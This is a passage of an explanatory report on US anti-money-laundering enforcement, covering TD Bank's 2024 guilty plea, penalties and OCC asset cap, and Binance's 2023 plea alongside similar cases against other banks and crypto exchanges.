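The single conspiracy count against TD Bank covered its inadequate AML programme, false currency reports and money laundering. The two counts against the holding company, set out in Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, did not include money laundering. Toronto-Dominion, the group's parent, was not a defendant. It promised to cooperate and to certify its American companies' compliance, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it over the admitted conduct. By contrast, HSBC's 2012 deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) included charges against its London parent.

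The laundering part of the plea had little to do with Sze. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), TD forfeited $412.9 million for the false reports about his cash and $39.6 million for the laundering conspiracy. The smaller forfeiture was for a separate scheme in which criminals paid money into TD accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five branch employees helped them, taking bribes of $50 to $2,500 for each account they opened. US law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. TD's guilty plea to conspiring to launder money, the first by a US bank, was therefore based on what five junior employees did. Its executives' admitted fault was neglecting the controls that could have stopped those employees.

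Prosecutors based the criminal fine on a provision of the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) that allows $500,000 for every day a bank lacks an adequate programme. They had never before sought the maximum daily amount, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). The published figures are consistent with applying that amount to the 3,591 days from the start of January 2014 to the end of October 2023, which gives $1,795.5 million. A 20% discount for partial cooperation lowers that to $1,436.4 million, and a reduction of about $2 million for executive bonuses that TD had clawed back brings it to roughly the final $1,434.5 million. The ordinary sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of $300 million to $600 million.

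TD might have earned a larger discount on its penalty, but it did not report its misconduct and, while cooperating, failed to tell prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring of clearing house payments.

The four agencies announced penalties totaling $3.76 billion, but TD owed about $3.09 billion after credits. The Justice Department credited TD for the Federal Reserve penalty, and FinCEN credited $543 million in payments to the OCC and the Justice Department.

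| Agency | Assessed ($ million) | Credit for other payments ($ million) | Left to pay ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Justice Department | 1,886.9 | 123.5 | 1,763.4 |
| FinCEN | 1,300.0 | 543.0 | 757.0 |
| OCC | 450.0 | none | 450.0 |
| Federal Reserve | 123.5 | none | 123.5 |
| Total | 3,760.4 | 666.5 | 3,093.9 |

Both companies received five years' probation. The plea agreements require a monitor for three years, and FinCEN's order requires one for four. The same person may do both jobs.

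### How a plea differs from a DPA

Ten days before the pleas, another company in the group, TD Securities, obtained a DPA over hundreds of episodes of unlawful trading in US government bonds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Securities, Deferred Prosecution Agreement (DPA)* (2024). Prosecutors could have offered TD Bank one too. In the plea agreement, they stressed how long the bank's failures lasted, how many levels of staff were involved, and that regulators had already penalised the bank for AML failures in 2013.

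Guilty pleas and deferred prosecution agreements involve similar admissions. TD accepted a detailed statement of facts, agreed that prosecutors could have proved it beyond a reasonable doubt, and promised not to contradict it in public. HSBC had accepted its own statement on the same standard of proof. Unlike HSBC, TD also pleaded guilty and has a conviction that stays on its record. Neither kind of deal settles every allegation. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of the regulators' findings (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

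Judges have far more power over a guilty plea than the appeals court in the HSBC case left them over a DPA. TD and the prosecutors had agreed on a specific sentence, which the court could accept or reject, and TD could have withdrawn its plea after a rejection. Judge Esther Salas used little of this power. The transcript of the sentencing, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), records a hearing of about an hour on 7 November 2024. Salas had no pre-sentence report from probation officers, because both sides had waived it. She said that she had never disturbed an agreement of this type since joining the bench in 2011, and that she relied largely on the lawyers, who knew the evidence better.

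TD's probation requires it to hire a monitor, commit no further crimes and cooperate with investigators, but the court does not supervise the bank's reforms. The plea agreement expressly excludes oversight of the monitor, and TD's compliance with the monitor's recommendations, from the conditions of probation. The monitor reports to the Justice Department, as HSBC's did. However, if prosecutors want to end or extend the monitorship during probation, they and the bank must ask the judge to change the conditions, which a DPA would not require.

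The consequences of a breach differ more. A firm that breaks a DPA faces trial on charges it has already admitted in substance, and could receive its first conviction. TD has already been convicted, but the court can revoke probation and sentence the companies again. Prosecutors can also bring further charges, using TD's own statements as evidence, and they alone decide whether it has broken the agreement. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that if TD failed to cooperate it would "again be subject to criminal prosecution", according to Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against Td Bank*. A DPA arguably gives a firm more to lose, provided its managers believe prosecutors would go to trial, which HSBC's managers had reason to doubt.

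### The charter, and whether a collapse followed

Much of the fear in 2012 was that HSBC would lose its US charter. The OCC must open revocation proceedings if a bank is convicted under the main money-laundering statutes, but may decide whether to open them after a conviction for a BSA offence. In these proceedings it considers whether senior executives were involved, how far the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose banking services. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has similar powers to end the deposit insurance of state-chartered banks, and few banks could survive losing it.

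The form of TD's plea probably avoided the mandatory review. Prosecutors charged the bank under the general conspiracy statute, with laundering as one aim of the conspiracy, rather than under the laundering statute itself. They brought the separate BSA counts against the holding company, which has no bank charter to lose. This division also let them impose the large daily fine on the holding company, while the bank's own fine was only $500,000. The plea agreement does not cite the charter as a reason for these choices, but it records that prosecutors weighed the harm a conviction might do to innocent employees, investors and customers.

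TD Bank kept its charter and continued to serve customers. On the day of the plea, it assured the public of its "financial strength, stability, and operational flexibility", according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*.

Two other foreign banks had earlier pleaded guilty and also survived. One was BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, which pleaded guilty in June 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions by moving billions of dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion, far more than HSBC or TD. President François Hollande had written to President Barack Obama to warn against a disproportionate penalty, much as George Osborne had intervened for HSBC. New York's regulator suspended some of BNP's dollar-clearing business for a year but let it keep its licence. BNP still made a small profit in 2014 and earned €6.7 billion the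 next year.

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiring to commit bank fraud. Its Estonian branch had served high-risk customers from Russia and elsewhere, and Danske misled American banks about its controls so that it could keep making dollar payments for them. About $160 billion passed through US banks this way. Danske forfeited roughly $2 billion and received three years' probation. In 2023 it made a profit of 21.3 billion kroner (about $3 billion).

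These outcomes weaken the argument that a large bank cannot survive a conviction, but all three banks negotiated their pleas in advance, and regulators had time to prepare. BNP and Danske were also foreign banks whose main licences came from their home countries. An unexpected indictment of a US bank, followed by a contested trial, might frighten depositors and trading partners much more. But prosecutors had also considered a negotiated plea for HSBC, and the later cases suggest that it could have survived one.

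### What the conviction added

A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) could have imposed nearly all of TD's practical obligations. The plea agreement requires better monitoring, regular testing and senior managers responsible for compliance. It bars bonuses for staff who fail compliance standards and provides for clawing back pay from wrongdoers, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea by a Major*. HSBC's DPA had contained similar terms, and a DPA can also require a very large payment.

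If TD soon repeated similar misconduct, the conviction would increase its fine under the sentencing guidelines. A completed DPA does not count as an earlier conviction. The plea also had a public significance that a DPA lacks. When Salas asked at the sentencing how the deal would deter other banks, the prosecutor pointed to the size of the penalties and the monitorship. Salas suggested that the unprecedented guilty plea was itself a message.

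That message has value even if it deters nobody, because it counters the complaint that the largest banks are subject to different criminal law from everyone else. TD's plea only partly answers that complaint, because the Canadian parent avoided charges and the conviction took a form that spared the bank an automatic review of its charter. The OCC imposed the tightest constraint on TD's business, a cap on its US assets, through a civil order that did not require a conviction.

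## TD Bank's asset cap and other limits on business

Unlike TD's one-time penalties, the asset cap that the OCC announced on the same day in October 2024 stays in place until the regulator accepts the bank's fixes. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, had warned in a January 2023 speech that the agency would "actively consider imposing growth restrictions" on banks that failed to correct known problems in time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. When he announced TD's cap, he blamed the bank's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls", according to Banking Dive.

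### The terms of the order

The cap limits the combined assets of TD's two US banks, TD Bank, N.A. and TD Bank USA, N.A., to their level on 30 September 2024, about $434 billion. A bank's assets are mainly the loans it has made and the bonds and cash it holds, so the cap restricts how much TD can lend and invest in the United States. It does not cover TD Securities or the group's Canadian and other global businesses, as TD Bank Group (2024) told investors.

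Under the consent order, the OCC applies the ceiling to the average of the bank's assets in the current quarter and the one before. TD could therefore end a quarter at $440 billion if it had ended the previous one at $428 billion or less. The OCC can temporarily suspend the limit in unusual circumstances.

TD had to submit a repair plan, with deadlines, to the OCC for approval. If the bank misses the deadline for meeting the order's requirements, the OCC may order it to cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year that it fails to comply. TD would have 30 days to propose how to make a cut and 60 days to carry it out once the OCC accepted the proposal. Three full cuts from $434 billion would leave about $349 billion. The percentage applies to the bank's latest reported assets, not to the $434 billion ceiling, so TD could face a cut even if its assets were well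 below the ceiling.

TD also needs the OCC's written clearance before it opens any branch or enters any new market. It needed clearance for every new product or service until the OCC accepted its procedures for judging their money-laundering risk. After that, the requirement covers only those with medium or high risk. Before the US banks pay a dividend or buy back shares, their boards must certify that the repairs have enough money and staff, and must describe the progress so far. This makes it harder for the Canadian parent to take profits out of the US business while underfunding compliance, as it had done under the flat budget.

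The cap stays until TD complies with every part of the order that requires action and the OCC terminates the order. The OCC must verify that the bank's changes work, and enough time must pass for the bank to show that they keep working. TD must also have an outside consultant search past transactions for suspicious activity the bank failed to report, and the OCC can widen that search. The order has no end date, and TD cannot appeal if the OCC refuses to terminate it.

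### Why a cap costs more each year

A bank knows the cost of a fine when it agrees to pay, but the cost of an asset cap depends on how long the cap lasts and how much the bank would otherwise have grown. The cap also changes the incentive to spend on compliance. For years TD saved money by putting off compliance fixes, but under the cap it can lose business if it delays.

According to FinCEN, TD Bank earned about $2.3 billion in 2023 on assets of about $367 billion, or roughly 63 cents for every $100. To illustrate the amounts involved, suppose that the cap keeps the bank's US assets at exactly $434 billion, and that without it they would have grown by 5% a year. Suppose also that the additional assets would have earned the same return, and that the bank would have held each year's additional assets for the whole year.

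| Year under the cap | Missing assets ($ billion) | Profit lost that year ($ million) | Total profit lost ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21.7 | 136 | 136 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 279 | 415 |
| 3 | 68.4 | 429 | 844 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 586 | 1,430 |
| 5 | 119.9 | 751 | 2,181 |
| 6 | 147.6 | 925 | 3,106 |

The first year's loss is less than 5% of the $3.09 billion TD paid in penalties, but by the end of the sixth year the cumulative loss is about as large as the penalties. The annual loss keeps rising because each year of missed growth adds to the earlier ones.

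These figures depend on the assumptions. If the additional assets earned 1% instead of 0.63%, the first year's loss would be $217 million. If the bank could not have found enough good borrowers, the loss would be smaller. The table also overstates the harm to shareholders, because a bank that isn't growing needs less capital and can return some of it to them.

### What TD did

TD made its US business considerably smaller than the cap required. TD Bank Group (2025) reported that it had sold or wound down $22 billion of US loans, largely because they earned low returns or did not fit its strategy. It used the proceeds, cash and maturing investments to repay $43 billion of short-term borrowing. By 31 October 2025, the two US banks had assets of $382 billion, $52 billion below the cap. At 5% growth a year, they would take more than two and a half years to reach it.

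TD also sold $31.9 billion of bonds at a loss of about $1.6 billion before tax and reinvested the proceeds at higher rates. It estimated that this added $500 million to its interest income in the financial year to October 2025 and would add about $550 million in the next. Giving up the loans reduced interest income by about $100 million in the first year and was expected to reduce it by $280 million in the second.

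TD put its total losses from restructuring its US balance sheet at $2.13 billion before tax. Not all of that was a cost of the cap, because replacing one bond with another does not shrink a bank, and TD could have done it without an order from the OCC. The income it gave up on the loans is closer to what the cap cost, although it might have wanted to drop some of those loans anyway.

Meanwhile, TD was rebuilding its controls, and by December 2025 it had a new transaction monitoring system with all the planned detection rules, stricter requirements for cash deposits at branches, and one system for all new investigations. Inaccurate currency transaction reports had been part of the guilty pleas almost two years before August 2026, when a better platform for these reports was still among TD's future projects, according to TD Bank Group's *Earnings News Release* (2026).

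TD spent US$561 million on US AML remediation in fiscal 2026 and expects to spend US$350 million to US$400 million in fiscal 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It had forecast about US$500 million for 2026 but raised the figure in August because searching old transactions was costing more than expected.

Chief executive Raymond Chun said in December 2026 that he was confident TD would complete its planned "management remediation actions" in calendar 2027. TD uses that term for work such as writing policies, installing systems and hiring staff. The bank's internal auditors, the monitor, the regulators and the Justice Department must then review the results. TD Bank Group has warned that these reviewers could require more work after 2027, so the cap could last well beyond that year.

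TD still plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve. It had 1,100 at the end of October 2025, down from 1,132 a year earlier. The OCC's decisions on the new branches may be an early sign of how much it trusts TD's repairs to its anti-money-laundering controls.

### Rising profits under the cap

When the OCC announced the cap, *TD Bank pleads guilty to anti-money-laundering failures, accepts U.S. growth limits* (Brownell, 2024) predicted that the restriction would be "a significant drag" on TD's earnings. The US retail bank produced about a third of the group's profit. Less than two years later, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported rapid profit growth in the US business. In the quarter to July 2026, that business earned US$771 million, 39% more than a year before.

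Much of that increase came from the comparison with a weak quarter in mid-2025, when TD was selling bonds and loans at a loss. Without those losses the increase was 11%, still healthy growth for a bank that had shrunk. TD was earning more on each dollar of assets. Its US net interest margin, roughly the gap between what a bank earns on its assets and what it pays for funding, rose from 2.77% in late 2024 to 3.25% a year later. It reached 3.50% in the quarter to October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *TD Bank Q4 2026* (2026), although average US deposits fell by 5%.

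So the cap did not stop TD from making more money, at least in the short run. It may even have pushed managers to drop weak loans they should have dropped earlier. But a bank can replace its worst assets only once, and then needs new lending to keep increasing its profits. In late 2025 an analyst quoted in American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* said TD had to show loan growth in the first half of 2026. Total US loans did not return to quarter-on-quarter growth until the three months to July.

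TD's profits rose under the cap, which shows that the bank could absorb it. The cap may still have reduced those profits, but nobody can observe what TD would have earned without it. The cost should be easier to see if TD reaches the $434 billion limit and has to turn down profitable business.

### Wells Fargo and N26

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve imposed an asset cap on Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, for abusing its customers, not for money laundering. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees had opened millions of accounts that customers might not have authorised. The cap held the whole company to its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. Executives at first expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve in a little over a year, but it did not lift the cap until June 2025, more than seven years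 after imposing it.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to $4.4 trillion in that time. Wells Fargo's cap doesn't explain all of the difference, since JPMorgan also bought the failed bank First Republic in 2023. Wells Fargo made a profit every year, but earned less in 2024 than in 2017. It replaced its chief executive and much of its senior management, and eventually persuaded the Federal Reserve that its controls had improved.

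Wells Fargo's experience suggests that a cap can keep pressure on a bank long after it has paid a fine, but that the pressure may work slowly and only on some problems. In September 2024, more than six years into the cap, the OCC found weaknesses in the bank's AML controls and restricted its new products.

In late 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited N26, a fast-growing online bank in Berlin, to 50,000 new customers a month, well below the number it had attracted in its best months. BaFin had already fined N26 for filing suspicious activity reports late and had appointed a special monitor. BaFin later raised the limit to 60,000 and removed it in June 2024.

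Limiting new customers addresses money laundering more directly than limiting assets. Every new account requires an identity check and adds transactions for the bank to monitor, so N26's limit left it with fewer new customers to check while it repaired its systems. TD's asset cap has little direct effect on laundering and works mainly by giving managers a reason to fix the controls. Da Ying Sze's network, for example, quickly emptied its TD accounts and would have added very little to the bank's total assets. The OCC's power over new products and branches addresses the laundering risk more directly than the cap does.

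N26's limit did not produce quick compliance either. In 2024 BaFin fined the bank €9.2 million for filing reports late during 2022, when the limit was already in force.

### Objections to growth limits

A growth limit canharm customers who did nothing wrong. A capped bank may refuse deposits, offer fewer loans or leave a line of business. Under its cap, Wells Fargo turned away some deposits from large companies. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve stopped counting certain emergency business loans towards the bank's cap so that it could make more of them. In a competitive market, other banks can usually take on the customers a capped bank turns away, but a small business that depends on one local lender may struggle to switch. A fine avoids this disruption, although a bank may try to recover the money by charging customers more.

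Growth limits also give regulators wide discretion. The OCC decides whether TD's repairs work, how long they must keep working and whether to order TD to cut its assets by 7%. TD waived its right to challenge the order in court. An overcautious regulator could keep a cap for years after a bank had fixed its problems, and one under political pressure could remove it too soon. Outsiders would struggle to detect either mistake because most of the evidence is confidential. But this discretion also prevents a bank from simply waiting for a deadline. HSBC's deferred prosecution agreement had a fixed term of five years, whereas TD has to persuade the OCC that its controls work.

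An asset cap has little effect on a firm that does not want to grow. TD had $52 billion of unused room under its cap in October 2025, so for now the threat of forced asset cuts may put more pressure on it than the cap itself. The parent can also expand outside the cap, in Canada or through TD Securities. An asset cap would be the wrong limit for a firm that earns fees on payments or trades and makes few loans. A regulator could instead restrict the firm's new customers, as BaFin did with N26, or shut it out of a market, as US authorities did by requiring Binance to leave the United States.

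## Binance 2023 and other exchanges that skipped customer checks

Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in July 2017, and within eight months it was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 21 November 2023 it pleaded guilty to three federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion and leave the United States. Unlike HSBC and TD Bank, which had AML programmes but underfunded and understaffed them, Binance had no written programme for its first year. Its managers also spent several years keeping American customers while telling the authorities that the exchange did not serve Americans.

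Customers use a cryptocurrency exchange to trade bitcoin and other digital tokens, or to swap them for ordinary money. Binance holds its customers' tokens in shared wallets and records who owns what in its own ledger. Its software matches customers' orders solely by price and time, according to OFAC's settlement announcement (2023). An exchange with many traders can fill orders faster and at better prices, which attracts more traders, so early growth is very valuable.

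Binance operated from abroad, but a foreign business that transmits money must follow the BSA if it operates "wholly or in substantial part" in the United States. Such a business must set up an AML programme within 90 days of starting, register with FinCEN within 180 days, and file SARs on suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. FinCEN found that Binance had served over a million US customers on its main site and employed more than 100 people in the country. Binance never registered that site and never filed a SAR.

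### An email address and a two-bitcoin limit

From July 2017 until August 2021, a new customer could open a Binance account with only an email address. They could then trade one token for another and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000.

The limit applied to each account, and one person could open many. BestMixer, a service that blended customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from, moved over $40 million in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. Thieves who robbed another exchange, Zaif, in September 2018 laundered 1,451.7 bitcoin through Binance in similar amounts. A senior manager called this "a type of standard money laundering" and saw no point in closing the accounts.

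Outside contractors had warned Binance about these accounts. One reported in August 2018 that a hacking group was cashing out stolen money in amounts just below the limit. Another explained in March 2019 that nobody could check customers against sanctions lists without at least their names. Binance began asking new customers for identification in August 2021 but let existing ones trade without it until May 2022. In February 2022, it had verified only 30% to 40% of its customers.

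Binance also let brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for their own clients without checking them itself, which allowed smaller exchanges to operate inside Binance. One was Garantex, a Russian exchange that OFAC sanctioned in April 2022. FinCEN counted nearly 100,000 transfers between Garantex and Binance from March 2019 to 2022.

### Blocking Americans in name only

In June 2019 Binance changed its terms of use to exclude Americans and announced a separate exchange for them, Binance.US. That September it claimed to have started blocking visitors from US internet addresses. In fact it only showed them a pop-up window, and anyone who clicked a button to declare that they were not American could keep trading, according to the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates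 US derivatives markets.

Monthly reports to Zhao showed that 19.9% of customers were in the United States in January 2020, and 17.8% that June. Later that year, Binance replaced the US label in its reports with "UNKWN", short for unknown. About 17% of registered users carried the new label in October, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*.

Binance wanted above all to keep the large trading firms. Its "VIP" customers produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading volume and revenue in 2019, and one American VIP accounted for 12% of all trading in October 2020. Many of these firms were market makers, which constantly offer to buy and sell so that other customers can trade immediately, and the exchange would have worked less well for everyone without them.

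In the summer of 2019 senior managers therefore met to plan how to keep American VIPs. If a firm had already submitted American documents, staff would contact it privately and ask for new ones in the name of an offshore company. If only its internet address showed that it was American, they would suggest a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. They started with the 22 most active American VIPs. By October 2020 the company had a written policy called "VIP Handling", under which staff moved a firm's fee level and withdrawal limits to its new account. When one broker complained that the registration form would not accept its founder's American passport, a Binance employee suggested choosing another country, such as the Cayman Islands.

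Binance also devised a procedure in 2019 for alerting VIPs to police inquiries. Staff could not tell a customer to run, because the company might get sued, but they could give what the instructions called "a good enough hint" by mentioning that a particular authority had investigated the account.

Binance.US was partly meant to draw regulators' attention away from the main site. A consultant's 2018 presentation proposed an American company that would attract regulators and "accept nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance". Managers sent the consultant a message rejecting the idea. But after the launch, the chief compliance officer, Samuel Lim, observed that regulators could now pursue Binance.US for the main site's past conduct, and the finance chief replied that this had been one of its purposes.

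### Sanctioned countries and criminal users

FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported. Lim told staff that Zhao's policy was not to report any, according to a Treasury statement on the IRS website.

The agencies' figures for particular groups of users are below. The prosecutors' figure for Iran comes from the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

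| Type of transaction | Number | Value | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| US users trading with people in sanctioned territories or on sanctions lists | 1,667,153 | $706 million | OFAC |
| US users trading with users in Iran | not given | $898.6 million | IRS |
| Unlicensed casinos and gambling sites | not given | over $1 billion | FinCEN |
| BestMixer | not given | $275 million in, $273 million out | Garland |
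| Hydra, a Russian online drug market | over 15,000 | over $250 million | FinCEN |
| Ransomware, from at least 24 strains | hundreds | tens of millions of dollars | FinCEN |
| Wallets linked to al-Qaeda | over 200 | several hundred thousand dollars | FinCEN |
| Wallets linked to child sexual abuse material | over 1,000 | hundreds of thousands of dollars | FinCEN |

The agencies must have used different methods, because OFAC's total for all sanctioned territories combined is smaller than the prosecutors' total for Iran alone. Garland gave a lower figure for Hydra, $106 million, but he counted only bitcoin that moved from Hydra to Binance. These amounts are also not comparable with the totals traced through HSBC and TD. Bitcoin transactions stay on a public record, so investigators can find every transfer between Binance and a known criminal wallet years later, which they cannot do with banknotes.

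The trades that violated sanctions averaged about $424 each. OFAC estimated that they made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's trading volume and earned the exchange operating income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The income from Iranian customers therefore hardly justified the risk. But Binance could not have reliably excluded them without checking every customer, and Zhao admitted he knew that identity checks would make some customers go elsewhere.

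### The $4.3 billion settlement

Binance pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, conspiring to operate without a licence or an effective AML programme, and breaking sanctions on Iran. Prosecutors did not charge it with money laundering. Zhao pleaded guilty to causing Binance's failure to maintain an effective AML programme, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison.

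The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) explains how prosecutors calculated the total. Binance forfeited $1,612.0 million in fees it had collected on US customers' transactions and $898.6 million for the full value of the trades between Americans and Iranians. The criminal fine was $1,805.5 million after a 20% discount for partial cooperation, the same percentage TD later received. The discount was not larger because Binance was slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings in which executives discussed US law.

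Four agencies announced amounts totaling almost $11.4 billion before credits. The CFTC's share comes from its *Binance and Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, Agree to Pay $2.85 Billion* (2023), whose $2.85 billion figure also includes $150 million from Zhao personally.

| Agency | Announced ($ million) | Credited or suspended ($ million) | Left to pay ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Justice Department | 4,316.1 | about 1,800 | about 2,516 |
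| FinCEN | 3,400.0 | 2,620 | 780 |
| CFTC | 2,700.0 | about 1,750 | about 950 |
| OFAC | 968.6 | 898.6 | 70 |
| Total | 11,384.7 | about 7,069 | about 4,316 |

The CFTC's final share is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other agencies' shares from the total. The Justice Department said it would credit about $1.8 billion towards the other settlements. That is almost exactly the amount of the criminal fine, so the department apparently expected to keep little more than the forfeiture.

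### Leaving the United States

FinCEN said the settlement would ensure Binance's "complete exit from the United States". The requirement covered Binance.com, but Binance.US, a separate company that Zhao also controlled, could continue operating.

Within 90 days of hiring a monitor, Binance had to review the users FinCEN had identified as having American ties, along with its 35 largest customers by revenue. It then had 21 days to report the results and another 60 to remove or restrict the American users. It must repeat the review every year, and its chief compliance officer must certify that it is complete. The order targeted the firms Binance had tried hardest to keep, although 35 customers is a tiny fraction of its more than 120 million users.

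The settlement includes two monitorships. According to Money Laundering News' *A Huge Monetary Penalty for Sprawling Allegations* (2023), the Justice Department's lasts three years, and Binance's probation starts only when that monitor does, so a delay in appointing the monitor does not shorten the probation. Zhao could not take part in running the company during those three years. FinCEN's monitorship lasts five years, and the agency can end it early or extend it by up to a year. FinCEN chooses the monitor from at least three candidates proposed by Binance. OFAC uses the same monitorship to check Binance's sanctions controls. Binance also had to pay a consultant to search its transactions from 2018 to 2022, and Binance then had to file the SARs it had skipped.

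FinCEN suspended $150 million of its penalty. Binance must pay that money within ten days if FinCEN, at its sole discretion, decides that Binance has broken any of these undertakings. The sum is less than 5% of FinCEN's penalty, and a company of Binance's size could easily afford it. The stronger threats are that FinCEN could reopen the case and seek maximum penalties, and that OFAC could ask for anything up to the legal limit, which for 1.67 million violations was about $592 billion. OFAC could never collect that much, but the limit lets it demand as much as Binance could pay.

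### BitMEX, KuCoin and OKX

Three other large offshore exchanges pleaded guilty to similar conduct. The earliest case was against BitMEX, which specialised in derivatives, which are contracts that let customers bet on a token's price without owning it. In 2021 it paid to settle civil charges that it had handled at least $209 million in transactions with darknet markets and mixing services and had failed to file at least 588 suspicious activity reports, according to King & Spalding's *AML Enforcement in 2023 No 'Grey Zones' for Cryptocurrency Providers*. The criminal case against the company came later.

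| Exchange | Conduct | Plea | Payment | Business restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | Let customers, including Americans, trade with only an email address until 2020 | July 2024: no adequate AML programme | $100 million civil settlement; $100 million criminal fine | Two years' probation |
| KuCoin | Required no identification until 2023; about 1.5 million registered US users | January 2025: unlicensed money transmitting | $184.5 million forfeiture; $112.9 million fine | Out of the US for at least two years; outside consultant |
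| OKX | Banned Americans on paper but sought their business; an employee told one to give a false country | February 2025: unlicensed money transmitting | $420.3 million forfeiture; $84.4 million fine | Outside consultant until February 2027 |

KuCoin's restriction is similar to Binance's but smaller in scale. The *External Compliance Consultant Framework* (2025) attached to its plea agreement requires KuCoin to review the controls it uses to identify and block American users, and a consultant to test them. OKX had no such ban, and an affiliate opened an exchange for Americans in April 2025, two months after OKX's plea. BitMEX was convicted, but President Trump pardoned the company in March 2025.

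### Whether growing first paid

Lim had predicted that if Binance solicited Americans, the result would be "CFTC = civil case = pay a fine and settle". When the case ended, the CFTC's enforcement director called this "a poor business decision", though it may not have been one.

A rough test is to compare what each exchange paid with the fees it earned from US customers. The last column shows the chance of punishment at which breaking the law would stop being profitable, assuming the firm cared only about money and expected to pay either the full amount or nothing. Binance, for example, earned $1,612 million and paid $4,316 million, so its expected penalty would have equalled its fees if the chance of punishment were 37%.

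| Exchange | Fees from US customers ($ million) | Total payment ($ million) | Paid per dollar of fees | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binance | 1,612.0 | 4,316.1 | $2.68 | 37% |
| KuCoin | 184.5 | 297.4 | $1.61 | 62% |
| OKX | 420.3 | 504.7 | $1.20 | 83% |

All three paid more than they had earned from Americans, so on this measure none of them profited once caught. But an exchange starting out in 2017 might reasonably have estimated its chance of punishment at well below 83%, or even below 37%. BitMEX appears to have done better than these three. In 2020 the CFTC alleged that it had earned more than $1 billion in fees, though from customers worldwide. Its two penalties totaled $200 million.

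Fees are a poor measure of the gain, however. They overstate it because they don't subtract the exchange's costs, but they also leave out the benefit to the rest of the business from American traders making it easier for everyone else to trade. In September 2019, Zhao wrote that Binance would not have become so big if it had blocked Americans from the first day, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". The fees in the table also exclude those from customers in other countries who were attracted by the lack of identity checks.

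In a lawsuit it filed in June 2023 and dropped in 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Binance had taken in at least $11.6 billion in revenue between June 2018 and July 2021. The settlement cost a little over a third of that. Binance is private and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the revenue was profit or how much Binance would have earned with proper checks.

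Binance handled roughly half of the spot trading (purchases for immediate delivery) on centralised exchanges in 2021 and about 60% in 2022, according to FinCEN. The data firm CCData, which measures the market somewhat differently, put Binance's share at 55% in early 2023 and 34% that September, so most of the fall came before the guilty plea. The lawsuits from the CFTC and the SEC probably contributed, but Binance had also ended a popular offer of free bitcoin trading in March. It was still the largest exchange in 2024 and 2025.

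Zhao apparently kept his shares, and Forbes put his fortune at more than $10 billion around the time of the plea, Money Laundering News reported. Growing first and settling later seems to have been very profitable, at least for the owner, even after the fine, though he also lost his job and spent a few months in custody.

More cautious exchanges could also succeed. Coinbase, an American exchange that registered with FinCEN and identified its customers, had revenue of $7.8 billion in 2021. (New York's financial regulator later fined it $50 million for weaknesses in its checks.) But Coinbase handled far less trading than Binance, and FinCEN concluded that Binance's violations had given it an unfair advantage over competitors that paid for compliance.

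### Were the rules unclear?

Offshore exchanges have often argued that nobody could tell which American rules applied to them. People anywhere can open a website, and the BSA does not specify how many American customers amount to a "substantial part" of a business. US agencies also disagreed about whether tokens were securities, commodities or something else. Zhao called Binance's situation a "grey zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023).

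The BSA rules were clearer than that. FinCEN had explained in 2013 guidance that cryptocurrency exchanges were money transmitters. In July 2017, the month Binance launched, FinCEN penalised BTC-e, an exchange run from Russia that also let customers trade without identification. Soon after Lim joined Binance in 2018, a contractor briefed him on the similarities between the two exchanges' practices.

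Internal messages show that managers understood the problem. In June 2019 Zhao told a senior employee that a company serving Americans had to give its data to American regulators. In February 2020 Lim wrote, "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users", and said Binance should get them "through other creative means". The CFTC alleged that in November 2020 a compliance officer told Lim she had no confidence in the system for blocking restricted countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *The Most Striking Claims in the CFTC's Lawsuit Against Binance*.

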